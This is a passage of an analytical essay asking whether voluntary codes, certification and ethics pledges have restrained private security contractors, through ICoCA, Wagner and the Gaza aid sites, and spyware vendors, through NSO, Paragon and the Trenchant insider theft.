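A company that wants ICoCA's certificate first hires an outside certification body to audit it against one of a few written standards. The main ones for work on land are PSC.1, an American standard from 2012, and ISO 18788, an international one from 2015. *Private Military and Security Companies and Gendered Human Rights Challenges* (MacLeod and van Amstel, 2022) explains that ICoCA regards these standards as only partly meeting the Code, so the company must satisfy some further requirements. It must also renew the certificate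 periodically.

PSC.1 and ISO 18788 are management standards. An auditor checks, for example, that the company has a procedure for investigating shootings, keeps records of its use, and corrects the faults it finds. These checks are worthwhile because a company that keeps no record of shootings is unlikely to prevent future ones. But the auditor rarely sees a guard fire a weapon, and relies on the company's files to learn most of what happened between visits.

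### Signing and being checked

By September 2013, 708 companies had signed the Code. ICoCA opened that month with 135 member companies, only about one for every five that had signed. Joining meant paying dues and accepting monitoring, whereas signing had been free and did not commit companies to inspections.

The number of companies in the association did not rise steadily after that. ICoCA (2025) reports that it has grown by nearly 18% a year since 2022 and had 177 companies at the end of October 2025. That implies it had roughly 110 companies in 2022, fewer than when it started nine years earlier.

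Of the 177 companies, 85 were certified. Another 22 were transitional members, still working towards a certificate, and the other 70 were affiliates, which accept the Code but need not obtain one. Certification has grown since January 2021, when only 34 companies had it. In the minutes of its April 2026 board meeting, ICoCA (2026) reports 189 companies, more than half of them certified. The number of certified companies is still a small fraction of the number that signed the Code.

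### What buyers changed

Governments gave companies a reason to do more than sign the Code. Congress told the Pentagon to adopt standards for its security contractors. The Pentagon paid for the development of PSC.1, then required its contractors to comply with it. In 2013 the State Department said it expected to require ICoCA membership from bidders for its next big contract to protect diplomats. Switzerland legally required security companies that operate abroad from its territory to adhere to the Code.

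Blackwater had shown that a company could leave IPOA and keep its customer. Under these requirements, a company that leaves ICoCA may now lose the right to bid. The American rules brought in few new members at first, however, probably because companies without American contracts had little reason to pay for an audit.

The recent growth has come from other buyers. ICoCA's staff told a board member in April 2026 that tender requirements were largely driving it, particularly in Iraq and Somalia. Swiss embassies also write certification into their contracts. The staff added that some companies join because they agree with ICoCA's mission. Some affiliates never seek certification, either because they cannot manage the audit or because no customer asks for it.

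Iraq comes closest to having the kind of industry norm that the safer-participant argument needs. More ICoCA companies operate there than in any other country, and ICoCA says that most of the larger private security companies in Iraq have now joined. Admiration for a careful competitor was not enough to make companies join, since they also needed buyers' tender requirements. But companies that had agreed to a shared code made it much easier for buyers to write demanding tenders.

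In Uganda, the oil company TotalEnergies requires every security company on its East African pipeline project to join ICoCA. The association sent a film crew there in 2026 to show how the requirement was raising standards. One of the companies it filmed was Saracen Uganda, which people linked to Executive Outcomes helped to set up in the 1990s. Its involvement with ICoCA is a notable change for a company with those origins, but a promotional film is weak evidence of how its guards behave.

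A requirement in a tender has little effect if the buyer does not care about it. At the June 2025 board meeting, according to the minutes from ICoCA (2026), directors worried about clients who looked only for the lowest price. The minutes also record that the number of approved certification bodies had risen from eight in 2023 to fifteen. More auditors make certification practical in more countries, but they also give a company more choice about who audits it. Subcontracting is another gap, because a certified company can win a contract and hand the work to a smaller firm that nobody has audited. ICoCA has made stronger oversight of such arrangements a priority.

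A standard can also lose its international safeguards as it spreads. An ICoCA company has asked the association to accept a Chinese national standard, GB/T 42675, as a basis for certification. According to the October 2025 minutes from ICoCA (2026), the Chinese standard overlaps with ISO 18788 by 95%, but replaces references to international law and to bodies such as ICoCA with Chinese equivalents. The overlap is good evidence that ISO 18788 was influential, but the replacements defeat the purpose of an international standard, which is to prevent a company's own government from being the only judge of its conduct. The compliance committee split five to one on the request, and ICoCA has yet to decide.

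### Do audits reach the guards?

MacLeod and van Amstel read the published human rights policies and complaints procedures of all 34 companies that held ICoCA's certificate in January 2021. These should have been the association's best members. The researchers checked whether the documents dealt with sex discrimination, sexual exploitation and violence, and harassment, and whether the complaints procedures took account of obstacles that women might face.

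Eight of the 34 companies published no human rights documents, and three more published some documents but no human rights policy. Only 13 mentioned sexual exploitation or sexual violence, although the Code has a paragraph on them. Seven had no complaints procedure. Many of the others offered only an email address, and some had broken links or gave instructions only in English. None of the procedures specifically addressed harm or discrimination based on gender.

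MacLeod and van Amstel dropped a planned deeper study because there was so little to read. They asked why auditors and ICoCA had judged these complaints procedures compliant when PSC.1 and ISO 18788 both require companies to reduce language and education barriers. The gaps were especially common among the most recently certified companies, and a study by MacLeod and Rebecca DeWinter-Schmitt had found similar ones in 2019. Both researchers had helped draft guidelines for the industry.

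The study does not show that the guards behaved badly. A company with a poor website may have a community officer whom local people trust, a kind of outreach the researchers did not examine, and companies may also ignore excellent policies. But if certification did not ensure that companies published a usable complaints procedure, which is easy to check online, it is hard to be confident that it controls how guards behave on duty.

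ICoCA has since proposed amending the Code to let companies use other channels for complaints where a website is not the best one. This could help, because few people have internet access in many of the places where guards work. ICoCA's other reason was that some companies prefer not to have a website so they can keep a low profile. The change would make it harder for outsiders to check on those companies.

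ICoCA also has companies complete a regular self-assessment of their policies and practices. It can use the answers to decide where to offer training or ask questions, and a company that has to count its complaints may start to investigate them. But the answers are an unreliable measure of abuse. A company with a good reporting system will have more incidents to declare than one whose guards report nothing, so an honest company can look worse. Similarly, a rise in the share of companies that report having a human rights policy does not show that more of them have one or that abuse has declined.

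The complaints record is also hard to interpret. ICoCA received nine complaints in the year to October 2025 and turned away nine others because they concerned organisations that were not security companies. It had seven active compliance concerns and ended no company's membership. Nine complaints across 177 companies might mean that abuse is rare, or that few victims know ICoCA exists. Minutes from ICoCA (2025) show that three companies were due to receive termination letters in 2024, so expulsion is possible. However, the letters may have been for reasons such as unpaid dues rather than abuse.

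ICoCA made its first field-based review in December 2024, eleven years after it opened. UN human rights experts had raised allegations of abuse at the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, where a certified company, SGA, provides the guards. ICoCA interviewed local groups, guards, managers and police, and found no credible evidence that SGA had abused anyone or broken the Code. These interviews were a much better check than reading a manual. But ICoCA's remit covered only the private guards, and many of the worst accusations over the years have concerned the Tanzanian police who also protect the mine, so even a fair finding in SGA's favor leaves open whether people living nearby are safe.

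The mine's operator, Barrick, is also a non-voting observer at ICoCA, and in March 2026 ICoCA gave one of its Responsible Security Awards to SGA's business in Kenya. These links show how close ICoCA is to the companies it monitors, though they don't show that the review was biased. ICoCA also depends on those companies' dues.

The best evidence that how auditors are paid affects their findings comes from pollution audits. In Gujarat, India, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment at 473 factories. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were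 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

So audits can change conduct, provided that the auditor does not depend on the company for its next job. A security company normally chooses and pays its certification body, as the Gujarat factories did. Security work is also harder to audit than pollution, because an auditor can measure a chimney's emissions again but cannot observe a past shooting. ICoCA could still adopt the other parts of the experiment by assigning auditors itself, paying them from members' dues and sending a second team to a random sample of sites.

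### Competition and performance

Competition might discipline contractors even without a code. A private military company that earns its money from a war has some reason to let it drag on. Seden Akcinaroglu and Elizabeth Radziszewski (2013) studied civil wars in Africa from 1990 to 2008 and found that wars tended to be shorter when more companies were competing for the government's business. They argued that a company that can easily lose its contract has to produce results, and developed this idea into a theory of market accountability in a 2020 book, *Private Militaries and the Security Industry in Civil Wars*.

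This gives some support for letting more firms into the market, but it measures how long wars last. Shorter wars can save many lives, but a war can also end quickly because a contractor was extremely brutal, and a client who cares only about winning will reward that. Governments that can afford several companies may also have been more likely to win anyway. Competition makes contractors more accountable to their clients, which protects civilians only if the clients want them protected.

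Measuring whether the Code reduced abuse would require comparing incidents at certified and uncertified companies doing similar work, before and after certification. Deborah Avant and Kara Kingma Neu's Private Security Events Database provides some of the necessary data for Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, but it covers only 1990 to 2012, and ICoCA opened in 2013. No study seems to have made the comparison for the years since.

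### Wagner

The Code does not restrain a company like Russia's Wagner Group, because neither the company nor its customers want it, and threatening to withhold American contracts would not change that. Wagner, led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, fought in Ukraine, Syria, Libya and several sub-Saharan countries. Russia has never endorsed the Montreux Document, and private military companies have no clear legal status there. Even so, Vladimir Putin said in June 2023 that the Russian state had fully financed Wagner.

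Wagner could have passed Executive Outcomes' old test. Wagner worked for the government of the Central African Republic and, from late 2021, for Mali's military rulers. Other states dealt with Mali's rulers much as they had dealt with Sierra Leone's junta. UN investigators concluded that Malian troops and foreign military personnel killed at least 500 people in the town of Moura in March 2022. Witnesses and Western governments identified the foreign personnel as Wagner.

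Mozambique hired Wagner in 2019 to fight insurgents in its gas-rich north. The heads of two rival companies told CNN that they had bid for the work and that Wagner was far cheaper. Wagner took losses and withdrew, and the government turned to Dyck Advisory Group, a company with Zimbabwean and South African roots. In 2021, Amnesty International accused Dyck of firing on civilians from helicopters, and the company's founder promised an independent legal inquiry. Neither hiring decision offers much evidence that good conduct wins contracts. A company that vets and trains its staff and pays for audits has costs that a less scrupulous bidder avoids, so the Code can put its members at a disadvantage when the buyer is indifferent to conduct.

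Prigozhin died in August 2023, two months after leading a mutiny, and Russia's defence ministry took over much of the business in Africa. Wagner ceased to be an independent company, but its work came more firmly under the control of a state that has no part in ICoCA. Only ten governments belong to the association, and years of effort to recruit more have had limited results, according to its board minutes. A binding rule might reach further. A UN working group has been discussing an international framework since the Human Rights Council created it in 2017. States were still negotiating a fourth draft when ICoCA joined the talks in April 2025 (ICoCA 2025).

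### The Gaza aid sites

Unlike Wagner, which belonged to a government outside the system, the companies that guarded food distribution in Gaza in 2025 came from the United States, which helped to build the system. The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a non-profit, registered in Delaware in February 2025 and opened its sites in late May. PNGO Portal (2025), a site for Palestinian non-governmental organisations, describes it as sponsored by the United States and Israel. The foundation's lead contractor, Safe Reach Solutions, hired UG Solutions to provide armed security.

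Both companies were new, and a careful buyer would normally look for a longer record before sending armed men into a starving crowd. UG Solutions was founded in 2023, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*, and had earlier recruited nearly 100 American special forces veterans for a Gaza checkpoint, for at least $1,100 a day. A former CIA employee had founded Safe Reach Solutions. The Intercept (2025) found that Wyoming had administratively dissolved the company that October because it had no registered agent.

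The UN human rights office counted 859 deaths near the foundation's sites between 27 May and the end of July. It attributed most killings of people seeking food to the Israeli military, so the figure does not measure what the contractors did. Some of the accusations against the contractors came from their own colleagues, who told the Associated Press that guards had fired live ammunition, stun grenades and pepper spray as Palestinians scrambled for food. The news agency said it could not independently verify their accounts.

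The companies disputed this account. Safe Reach Solutions said that nobody had been seriously injured at its sites, and that guards had fired live rounds only in scattered incidents, into the ground and away from civilians. UG Solutions told NDTV's *Inside An American Mercenary Group Accused Of War Crimes In Gaza* that its staff relied mainly on bullhorns, sound grenades and pepper spray, and that it was bringing security and humanitarian work together. Journalists could not enter the sites, which lay in zones under Israeli military control. An independent monitor with access could have done much to settle these disputes.

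In June the International Commission of Jurists (2025) and other rights groups warned the foundation and both contractors to stop or risk legal liability. Palestinian organisations argued that the scheme contradicted the Montreux Document. Critics could therefore use the standard to judge companies that may never have accepted it, but it gave them no means of inspecting those companies.

ICoCA appears to have made no public statement about the contractors, and it is unclear whether either company belonged to it. Its board met on 16 June 2025, about three weeks after the sites opened, and the minutes contain nothing about Gaza. They record a "highly constructive" exchange with the State Department earlier that month, whose main topics included critical minerals and maritime security. The minutes of the October meeting mention Gaza once, as the presumed reason for a surge of interest in membership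 from Egypt and Lebanon.

If the companies were not members, ICoCA could not investigate them, because its complaints procedure covers only members and affiliates. It could still have said publicly what the Code requires of guards at a food distribution site. Its silence is awkward because the United States is a member government with a seat on the board, and the State Department approved $30 million for the foundation that June. The American certification rules apply to the government's own security contracts, but here the money went to a non-profit, which hired a contractor, which hired the guards, and neither the non-profit nor the contractor had to impose those rules.

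Gaza is also relevant to whether respectability enlarges the market. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New Humanitarian Actors* (2026) traces how security contractors entered aid work in supporting roles in the 1990s and gradually took on more of it, as each expansion made them seem more legitimate and led to the next. Codes and certificates are one plausible source of that legitimacy. Once one aid agency has hired a certified company, others may find armed contractors unremarkable. It is impossible to say how much of the growth comes from the Code and how much from more dangerous wars, but companies regard membership as good for sales. The head of a Lebanese security company says on ICoCA's website that membership helps his firm to "gain a competitive advantage".

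The foundation closed after the October 2025 ceasefire, but UG Solutions stayed in the industry. The New Arab's *US firm in Gaza aid programme, criticised by UN, in talks* reports that the company said in early 2026 that it was discussing a new role in Gaza with the Trump administration's Board of Peace. Before signing a contract, the Board could require certification and open its sites to outside monitors. Buyers in Iraq have already shown that companies will accept certification when a contract depends on it.

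## Did spyware companies that promised restraint behave differently?

No outside body like ICoCA certifies the spyware companies that sell governments access to other people's phones, and the people under surveillance usually never find out. Two Israeli companies nevertheless promised restraint. NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware, did so in 2019 under a new owner, after years of reports that its customers had spied on journalists and dissidents. Paragon Solutions, founded the same year, presented itself as the ethical alternative to NSO.

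### Why governments want spyware

An ordinary wiretap cannot read encrypted messages, so police may have to hack a suspect's phone to see what a judge has authorized. The computer scientists Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau argued in *Lawful Hacking* (2014) that this is safer for the public than making companies build wiretap access into their products, which would weaken security for all their users. NSO says that its spyware is meant for fighting terrorism and crime and that it stops any abuse it discovers, Starks reports in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (2026). Lawfare, an American national security site, also argues that spyware is not inherently bad, and sees American investment in the industry as a chance to control it.

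These are good reasons for a government to have such tools and use them under warrant. They do not show that a private company can ensure that a government uses them lawfully after the sale, which a vendor must do to be a safer participant.

### NSO's promises under Novalpina

Novalpina Capital, a London private equity firm, agreed in February 2019 to buy a majority stake in NSO together with the company's founders. Unlike the previous owner, Francisco Partners, Novalpina replied to public letters from human rights groups. On 1 March it affirmed the UN Guiding Principles and committed to running NSO in accordance with them. In June it said it would unveil a new governance framework within 90 days to bring NSO into "full alignment" with the Principles.

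The rights groups welcomed the commitment, but Human Rights Watch's *Joint Open Letter to Novalpina Capital, CC* that April described problems with how it would work. NSO's Business Ethics Committee reviewed its sales, but Novalpina did not say who sat on the committee or what standards it applied. Two of the outside advisers who had examined NSO before the purchase reportedly held posts at Novalpina or at companies it owned. Novalpina also said that NSO could stop supporting a government after "proven misuse", but the investigation needed to prove this required the permission of the suspected agency, which would have reason to refuse if it had illegally spied on a journalist.

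Novalpina and NSO also cited secrecy when they declined to answer questions about particular cases. Citizen Lab is a research group at the University of Toronto that examines victims' phones for traces of spyware. Its *Letter to Novalpina Capital Regarding Statement on UN Guiding Principles* (2019) listed at least 31 reported abuses, including 25 in Mexico. Novalpina had replied that national security law prohibited disclosure of NSO's investigations. This may well have been true, but it meant that outsiders couldn't tell whether NSO had investigated thoroughly or at all.

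NSO introduced some of the measures Novalpina had promised. In September 2019 it published a human rights policy, and it made a board committee responsible for human rights. Its standard contracts required customers to use Pegasus only against crime and not to violate human rights. Two American law firms reviewed the programme. One called its assessment preliminary because much of the programme was still in draft, and the other declined to say whether the documents would meet the Guiding Principles in practice.

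In an open letter of April 2021, Amnesty International's *Rights Groups* (2021), eight rights groups reported that Novalpina had not published the assessment it had promised of NSO's effect on human rights. NSO had told a UN expert in December 2019 that it would publish summaries of how its new system was working, but it had not done so either. The company said that it turned away customers when the human rights risk was "unduly high". It did not define that term, so an outsider could not have told whether NSO later abandoned the limit.

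In its first transparency report, published in June 2021, NSO said it had turned down more than $300 million in sales because of human rights concerns. It did not name the governments it had refused, so the only source for the figure is NSO itself.

### What Pegasus's customers did

In May 2019, while Novalpina was still writing its framework, WhatsApp detected an attack on its users. It sued NSO in October, alleging that the company had tried to infect about 1,400 devices. AFP's *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (2019) quotes WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, as saying that the targets included more than 100 human rights defenders and journalists. It would be unfair to blame the new policy for an attack that happened before it existed.

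In July 2021, a group of news organisations published the Pegasus Project. Forbidden Stories, a Paris non-profit, and Amnesty International had obtained a list of about 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected as being of interest. NSO denied any connection to the list, and a number's presence on it does not prove that anyone hacked the phone. The phones are better evidence. Amnesty's laboratory examined 67 of them and found traces of an attempted or successful Pegasus infection on 37. Some of the traces dated from that same month.

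The United States put NSO on its Entity List in November 2021, so American companies needed a licence to supply it with technology. By then Novalpina's partners had fallen out, and the investors in its fund had taken control away from the firm and handed management to a consultancy, Berkeley Research Group. The Financial Times later reported that lawyers for NSO's lenders had complained that the consultancy was preventing the company from winning new customers. NSO had borrowed heavily to finance the 2019 purchase, and lenders who want their money back have little reason to favour a cautious sales policy.

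The private equity firm that made the 2019 pledge controlled NSO for little more than two years. Omri Lavie, one of NSO's founders, took over ownership in 2023. In October 2025 NSO confirmed that American investors, reportedly led by the film producer Robert Simonds, had bought control, and David Friedman, a former American ambassador to Israel, became its chairman. Private equity firms normally buy companies to sell them, so a pledge like this needs a way to bind the next owner.

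In Serbia, reports of abuse continued under each of these later owners. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) reported that its laboratory had, for the third time in two years, found Pegasus used against Serbian civil society. In 2026 the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, identified 14 more people targeted with spyware, including student activists and a member of parliament. The attacks came in the run-up to local elections in March. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) reported that one student's phone had contained Pegasus between December 2025 and January 2026. In October, Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reported that the rector of the University of Belgrade, who supports the student movement, was also a Pegasus victim that year.

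Nobody has proved which agency used Pegasus on the student. But NSO says it sells only to governments, and its customer targeted a student protester more than six years after the human rights policy came into force. The policy may have prevented sales elsewhere that nobody knows about, but it did not stop repeated use against civil society in a country where researchers had already publicly documented such use.

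### Paragon's narrower promise

Paragon had seen the US government blacklist its rival. It hired prominent American advisers, raised money from American venture capital funds and won the US government as a customer, according to an article carried by Packet Storm, a security news site. It also sought a list of allied countries where it could sell without US objection. *Paragon Solutions Spyware* (Schneier, 2023) quotes a press report in which people familiar with the matter said the list had 35 countries, most of them in the European Union.

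John Fleming, Paragon's executive chairman, described its customers as "a select group of global democracies", mainly the United States and its allies. TechRadar's *Israeli spyware company confirms US government and friends are customers* adds that the company explicitly prohibits the targeting of journalists. Paragon also claimed that its spyware, Graphite, was less intrusive than other products. Graphite reportedly gives access to a phone's messaging apps rather than to the whole phone. This would limit the intrusion, although a journalist's messages are often what most need protecting.

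Paragon seems to have been more selective than NSO. In *Paragon's Spyware*, Citizen Lab's director, Deibert, describes how the lab traced the computers behind Graphite and identified possible government customers in Australia, Canada, Cyprus, Denmark, Israel and Singapore. The list is incomplete, and it is doubtful whether Singapore is a democracy. Still, the list includes no government like those of Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, both of which reportedly used Pegasus.

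The screening failed in a different way. Citizen Lab shared its findings with WhatsApp's parent company, Meta, and in January 2025 WhatsApp announced that about 90 of its users had been targeted with Graphite. Many of them were in countries that are democracies by almost any standard. The Italian government said that seven appeared to be Italian and that others were in thirteen other EU countries and possibly elsewhere.

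Some of the 90 cases may not have been abuses, since police can use spyware lawfully. But Deibert names three Italians on whose phones Citizen Lab found traces of Graphite, and none was an obvious criminal. Francesco Cancellato edits Fanpage, a news site that had exposed young fascists in Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party. Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia helped found a charity that rescues migrants at sea, and Casarini had criticised the government's treatment of them.

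Paragon's rule about customers was much stricter than Executive Outcomes' but had the same gap, because a democratic government may also want to watch its critics.

### The break with Italy

Within a week of WhatsApp's announcement, Paragon had ended its Italian contract. A person familiar with the decision told Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida (2025), in *Owner of spyware used in alleged WhatsApp breach ends contract with Italy*, that the company first suspended the contract as a precaution. It then concluded that Italy had broken its terms of service and ethical framework. Paragon later confirmed the break publicly, and so became the first spyware company to name a customer after misuse of its product, according to Franceschi-Bicchierai (2025), in *Can an ‘ethical’ spyware maker justify providing its tech to ICE?*

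Paragon gave up a customer in an EU government, and NSO could not show the public that it had done as much. But Paragon acted only after outsiders had exposed the targeting. Nothing suggests that its own safeguards had detected a problem in Italy, and no one can know whether it would have ended the contract without the publicity.

Meloni's office denied that the government or its intelligence services were behind the alleged breaches. In June 2025, however, Copasir, the Italian parliament's intelligence oversight committee, said that the intelligence services had used Graphite against Casarini and Caccia, with legal authorisation, but found no evidence that they had used it against Cancellato. It also described the end of the contracts as a joint decision.

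Paragon disputed this, telling the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that it had offered the Italian authorities a way to check whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and that it ended the contracts because they did not accept. Italian officials defended the refusal on national security grounds, since the check would have shown a foreign company some of what their services were doing.

In March 2026 Italian prosecutors confirmed that someone had hacked Cancellato's phone. Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026) quotes its researcher John Scott-Railton asking why earlier official investigations had not revealed this. The confirmation makes Citizen Lab's analysis hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show who ordered the hack. By then the addition of the political adviser Francesco Nicodemo had brought the number of confirmed Italian targets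 to at least five, according to Citizen Lab's *Paragon*.

Casarini and Caccia are in some ways the harder cases for Paragon. If Copasir is right, the services had the approvals that Italian law requires and still spied on people who rescue migrants. A vendor would have grounds to object only if it promised more than lawful use, and it would then have to be willing to overrule an elected government about who is a legitimate target. Few governments would buy spyware on those terms.

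### What a vendor can see and switch off

A spyware vendor has much more control over its customers than Samuel Galton had over his. Phone makers keep fixing the weaknesses that spyware depends on, so the product soon stops working without the vendor's help. The vendor can therefore cut off a customer years after the sale, directly or by withholding updates. Court papers unsealed in 2024 showed that NSO had disconnected ten government customers for abuse.

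NSO has given conflicting answers about whether it can see what customers do. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, its chief executive said that the company had checked all its clients with "technological testing that cannot be forged", and that if anyone had acted against such a target, NSO would have been able to check. In June 2020 NSO told the UN expert David Kaye that, without a customer's cooperation, it could review only metadata, which was not enough to establish misuse. The signatories of Amnesty International's letter pointed out that if the 2020 statement was correct, NSO had no independent way to clear its customers over Khashoggi.

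NSO had an incentive to say it could see whom its customers targeted, and also an incentive to say it could not. If it can see the targets, it can vouch for its customers, and without that access its promise to investigate abuse means little. But seeing them also makes NSO share responsibility for what its customers do and gives it more to answer for in court.

In the WhatsApp case, the plaintiffs argued that NSO operated Pegasus itself. NSO replied that only its clients operate it and that its employees have no access to the intelligence those clients gather. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) quotes Amnesty's reading of NSO's internal documents, according to which NSO runs the infrastructure that delivers the spyware and relays its data, and monitors customers' systems. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can keep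 a system running without reading the messages that pass through it.

The title of that article refers to Donald Tusk's allegation in December 2026 that NSO "had full access" to what the previous Polish government had collected by using Pegasus on him and other opponents. NSO did not respond to requests for comment. Prosecutors charged nine people that week in connection with Poland's use of Pegasus.

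If Tusk is right, NSO could have seen that Poland's governing party was spying on its opposition. But Tusk was also complaining that a foreign company could read Polish intelligence, and most governments would likewise object to a vendor having the access it would need to catch abuse.

An independent inspector could get around this problem. According to Copasir, each use of Graphite leaves a record on a server that the customer controls. Paragon cannot read this record, and the customer cannot erase it. A judge or an oversight body with the right technical staff could examine the record without showing anything to Paragon. A vendor could make such inspections a condition of sale and disconnect any customer that refused them. Neither company seems to have required such inspections.

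In one case NSO did act on information about particular victims. In August 2020 it learned that a customer might have targeted Princess Haya and her lawyers during her custody dispute in London with her former husband, the ruler of Dubai. NSO alerted Cherie Blair, a British lawyer advising the company, so that she could warn them. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab discovered the hacking independently at about the same time. An English court later found that the ruler's agents were responsible. NSO ended the customer's contract and changed Pegasus so that foreign customers could no longer target British numbers.

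So a vendor can build a usage restriction into its product. Blocking a country's numbers is crude, because software can recognise that a number is British but not that it belongs to a journalist. NSO was also unusually well placed to hear about this case, and the victims were unusually well connected. NSO did not make a similar change for Serbia, where the targets were students and reporters.

In every other case described here, outsiders found the abuse. Citizen Lab, Amnesty and the SHARE Foundation examined phones, while WhatsApp and Apple warned users whose devices showed signs of an attack. Apple's warnings are especially important because victims who suspect nothing do not bring their phones to a laboratory. In the Serbian investigation, 11 of the 14 people were identified as targets only because Apple had warned them, according to SHARE Foundation (2026).

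### An insider at Trenchant

A company can choose its customers carefully and still lose control of its product. Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, developed hacking tools for the United States and a few close allies. L3Harris had formed it from two smaller companies, including Azimuth Security, which had a reputation for selling only to democracies. In October 2025 Trenchant's former general manager, the Australian Peter Williams, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets.

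Williams had stolen at least eight components of the company's tools over three years and sold them to a Russian broker that supplies the Russian government. The broker promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and he received about $1.3 million. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million. Williams had also overseen Trenchant's inquiry into the leak. A court sentenced him in 2026 to more than seven years in prison.

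Trenchant was the victim of this crime, and the case is not evidence that it chose its customers badly. But the case weakens the claim that selling only to allies keeps a tool in allied hands, because an employee with access can still steal the tool and sell it to someone else. Software is also easier to steal than a missile, and a thief can copy it without removing the original.

The case also bears on the rest of the safer-participant argument. If the careful firm had not built these particular tools, the Russian broker would have had to find others, which might have been worse, more expensive or slower to obtain. A careful firm's technical skill makes it a more valuable target for thieves and increases the harm a leak can do.

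### Did the careful firms enlarge the market?

*Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, is the most thorough public survey of the spyware industry. It covers 561 companies, investors and individuals in 46 countries that took part in the market at some point between 1992 and 2024. Most of the increase from 435 in the previous edition, a year earlier, reflects better research. Only 43 of the 130 additions were new in 2024, and the researchers had missed the others before. Only four of the 130 were vendors.

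The increase in American investors is more striking. Graham and colleagues counted 11 in the first edition, after removing L3Harris because it did not fit their definition, and 31 in the second. They single out AE Industrial Partners, a Florida private equity firm that bought Paragon in late 2024. They say American money is funding some of the worst abusers, rather than vendors who might improve the industry.

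The number of investors is a poor measure of how much surveillance there is. Twenty small investors may matter less than one large contract, and buying shares from an existing owner gives a vendor no new money. The survey also counts a company as active in 2024 unless there was evidence it had closed, which could overstate the number still in business. It does show that blacklisting some vendors did not stop Americans from investing in the industry.

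Paragon's finances offer more direct evidence. AE Industrial merged Paragon with REDLattice, an American cyber company, and in September 2026 REDLattice announced a deal to list the combined business on Nasdaq. Smalley (2026), in *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year*, reports that their combined revenue was $267 million in the year to June, up 29%. That implies revenue grew by roughly $60 million, from about $207 million the year before, in the period after the Italian scandal.

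Outsiders can't tell how much of the $60 million came from Graphite, because REDLattice sells other things. A rise in one company's revenue also doesn't show what share of its sales replaced a competitor's. NSO's troubles after 2021 must have left some governments looking for another supplier, and Paragon's sales to them would mostly replace NSO's. If those governments would otherwise have bought Pegasus, and Paragon holds them to stricter terms, the switch may have done some good.

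Paragon's sales to American agencies are more likely to have expanded the market. The Drug Enforcement Administration had used Graphite by 2022, according to press reports cited in Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025). Washington had blacklisted NSO, so an American agency could hardly have bought Pegasus instead. It might have turned to an American supplier such as Trenchant, or built its own tool. But Paragon could sell to these buyers only because of its respectability. If half of its sales were new, then under the displacement formula Graphite would have to do less than half as much harm per sale as the rival products it replaced to reduce total harm.

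A substitute for Pegasus can be much less convenient, as in Serbia. Amnesty found a different spyware program, NoviSpy, on two of the devices in the 2026 cases, and thinks the Serbian authorities installed such software while holding people in custody. Pegasus can infect a phone remotely, but a government with only NoviSpy would have to get hold of each phone first. Surveillance would continue, but the police could watch fewer people, and victims could more easily guess what had happened.

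Middlemen make all such estimates harder. Graham and colleagues identified ten resellers and brokers in Mexico alone, some of which used misleading contracts to hide that they were selling Pegasus. Roberts (2026), in a later *Mythical Beasts* report, calls intermediaries essential to the trade and a gap in current policy. A vendor that sells through them may not be screening the real buyer.

### Platforms and courts

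NSO ended up owing WhatsApp far less than a jury first awarded. The May 2025 award of about $168 million, almost all of it punitive damages, had seemed to cost NSO more than any human rights policy could. According to Hive Security (2026), a security blog, Judge Phyllis Hamilton later cut the punitive part to about $4 million, leaving a final judgment of $4,447,190. That was less than 3% of the original award.

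Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users. This order was potentially more damaging than the financial penalty, because a vendor might survive a penalty by treating it as a cost but cannot sell access to a service it is barred from targeting. NSO had told the court that such a ban could "force NSO out of business", according to a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

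The Wire (2026) reports that Meta asked Hamilton in June 2026 to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that it had begun to violate the injunction "almost immediately". In *Fighting Spyware* (2026), WhatsApp says that it disrupted attempts linked to NSO to trick its users. The campaign had fewer than ten targets, mainly in Jordan and Lebanon, according to Jungco (2026), in *Meta*. That is far fewer than the 1,400 targeted in 2019, so the injunction may have had some effect even if Meta's allegation is true. But NSO's customers may have moved to services the order does not cover, such as Apple's messaging service, which was used to infect the Serbian student's device.

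WhatsApp had the money, the engineers and the commercial motive to pursue a lawsuit for six years. Individual victims rarely have any of these. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) describes years of legal battles in Europe that have produced few answers because governments invoke national security to shield their use of spyware from scrutiny.

### Diplomacy and purchasing rules

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to bring together governments, companies and campaigners to address the spread of commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 it led to a voluntary code of practice for states, covering matters such as oversight, export controls and what to demand of vendors. Israel, home to many of the leading companies, did not join the original declaration, while Italy and Greece, which had their own spyware scandals, did.

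A vendor can cite such a process without giving anything up. NSO published a transparency report in January 2026, and TechNadu's *Spyware Vendor’s Pall Mall Claims Trigger Civil Society Backlash* describes the claims the company made about the Pall Mall Process. Experts from Citizen Lab and the digital rights group Access Now said there was little evidence of real reform. Like a security company that signed the 2010 code but never joined ICoCA, NSO could associate itself with a standard without facing inspection.

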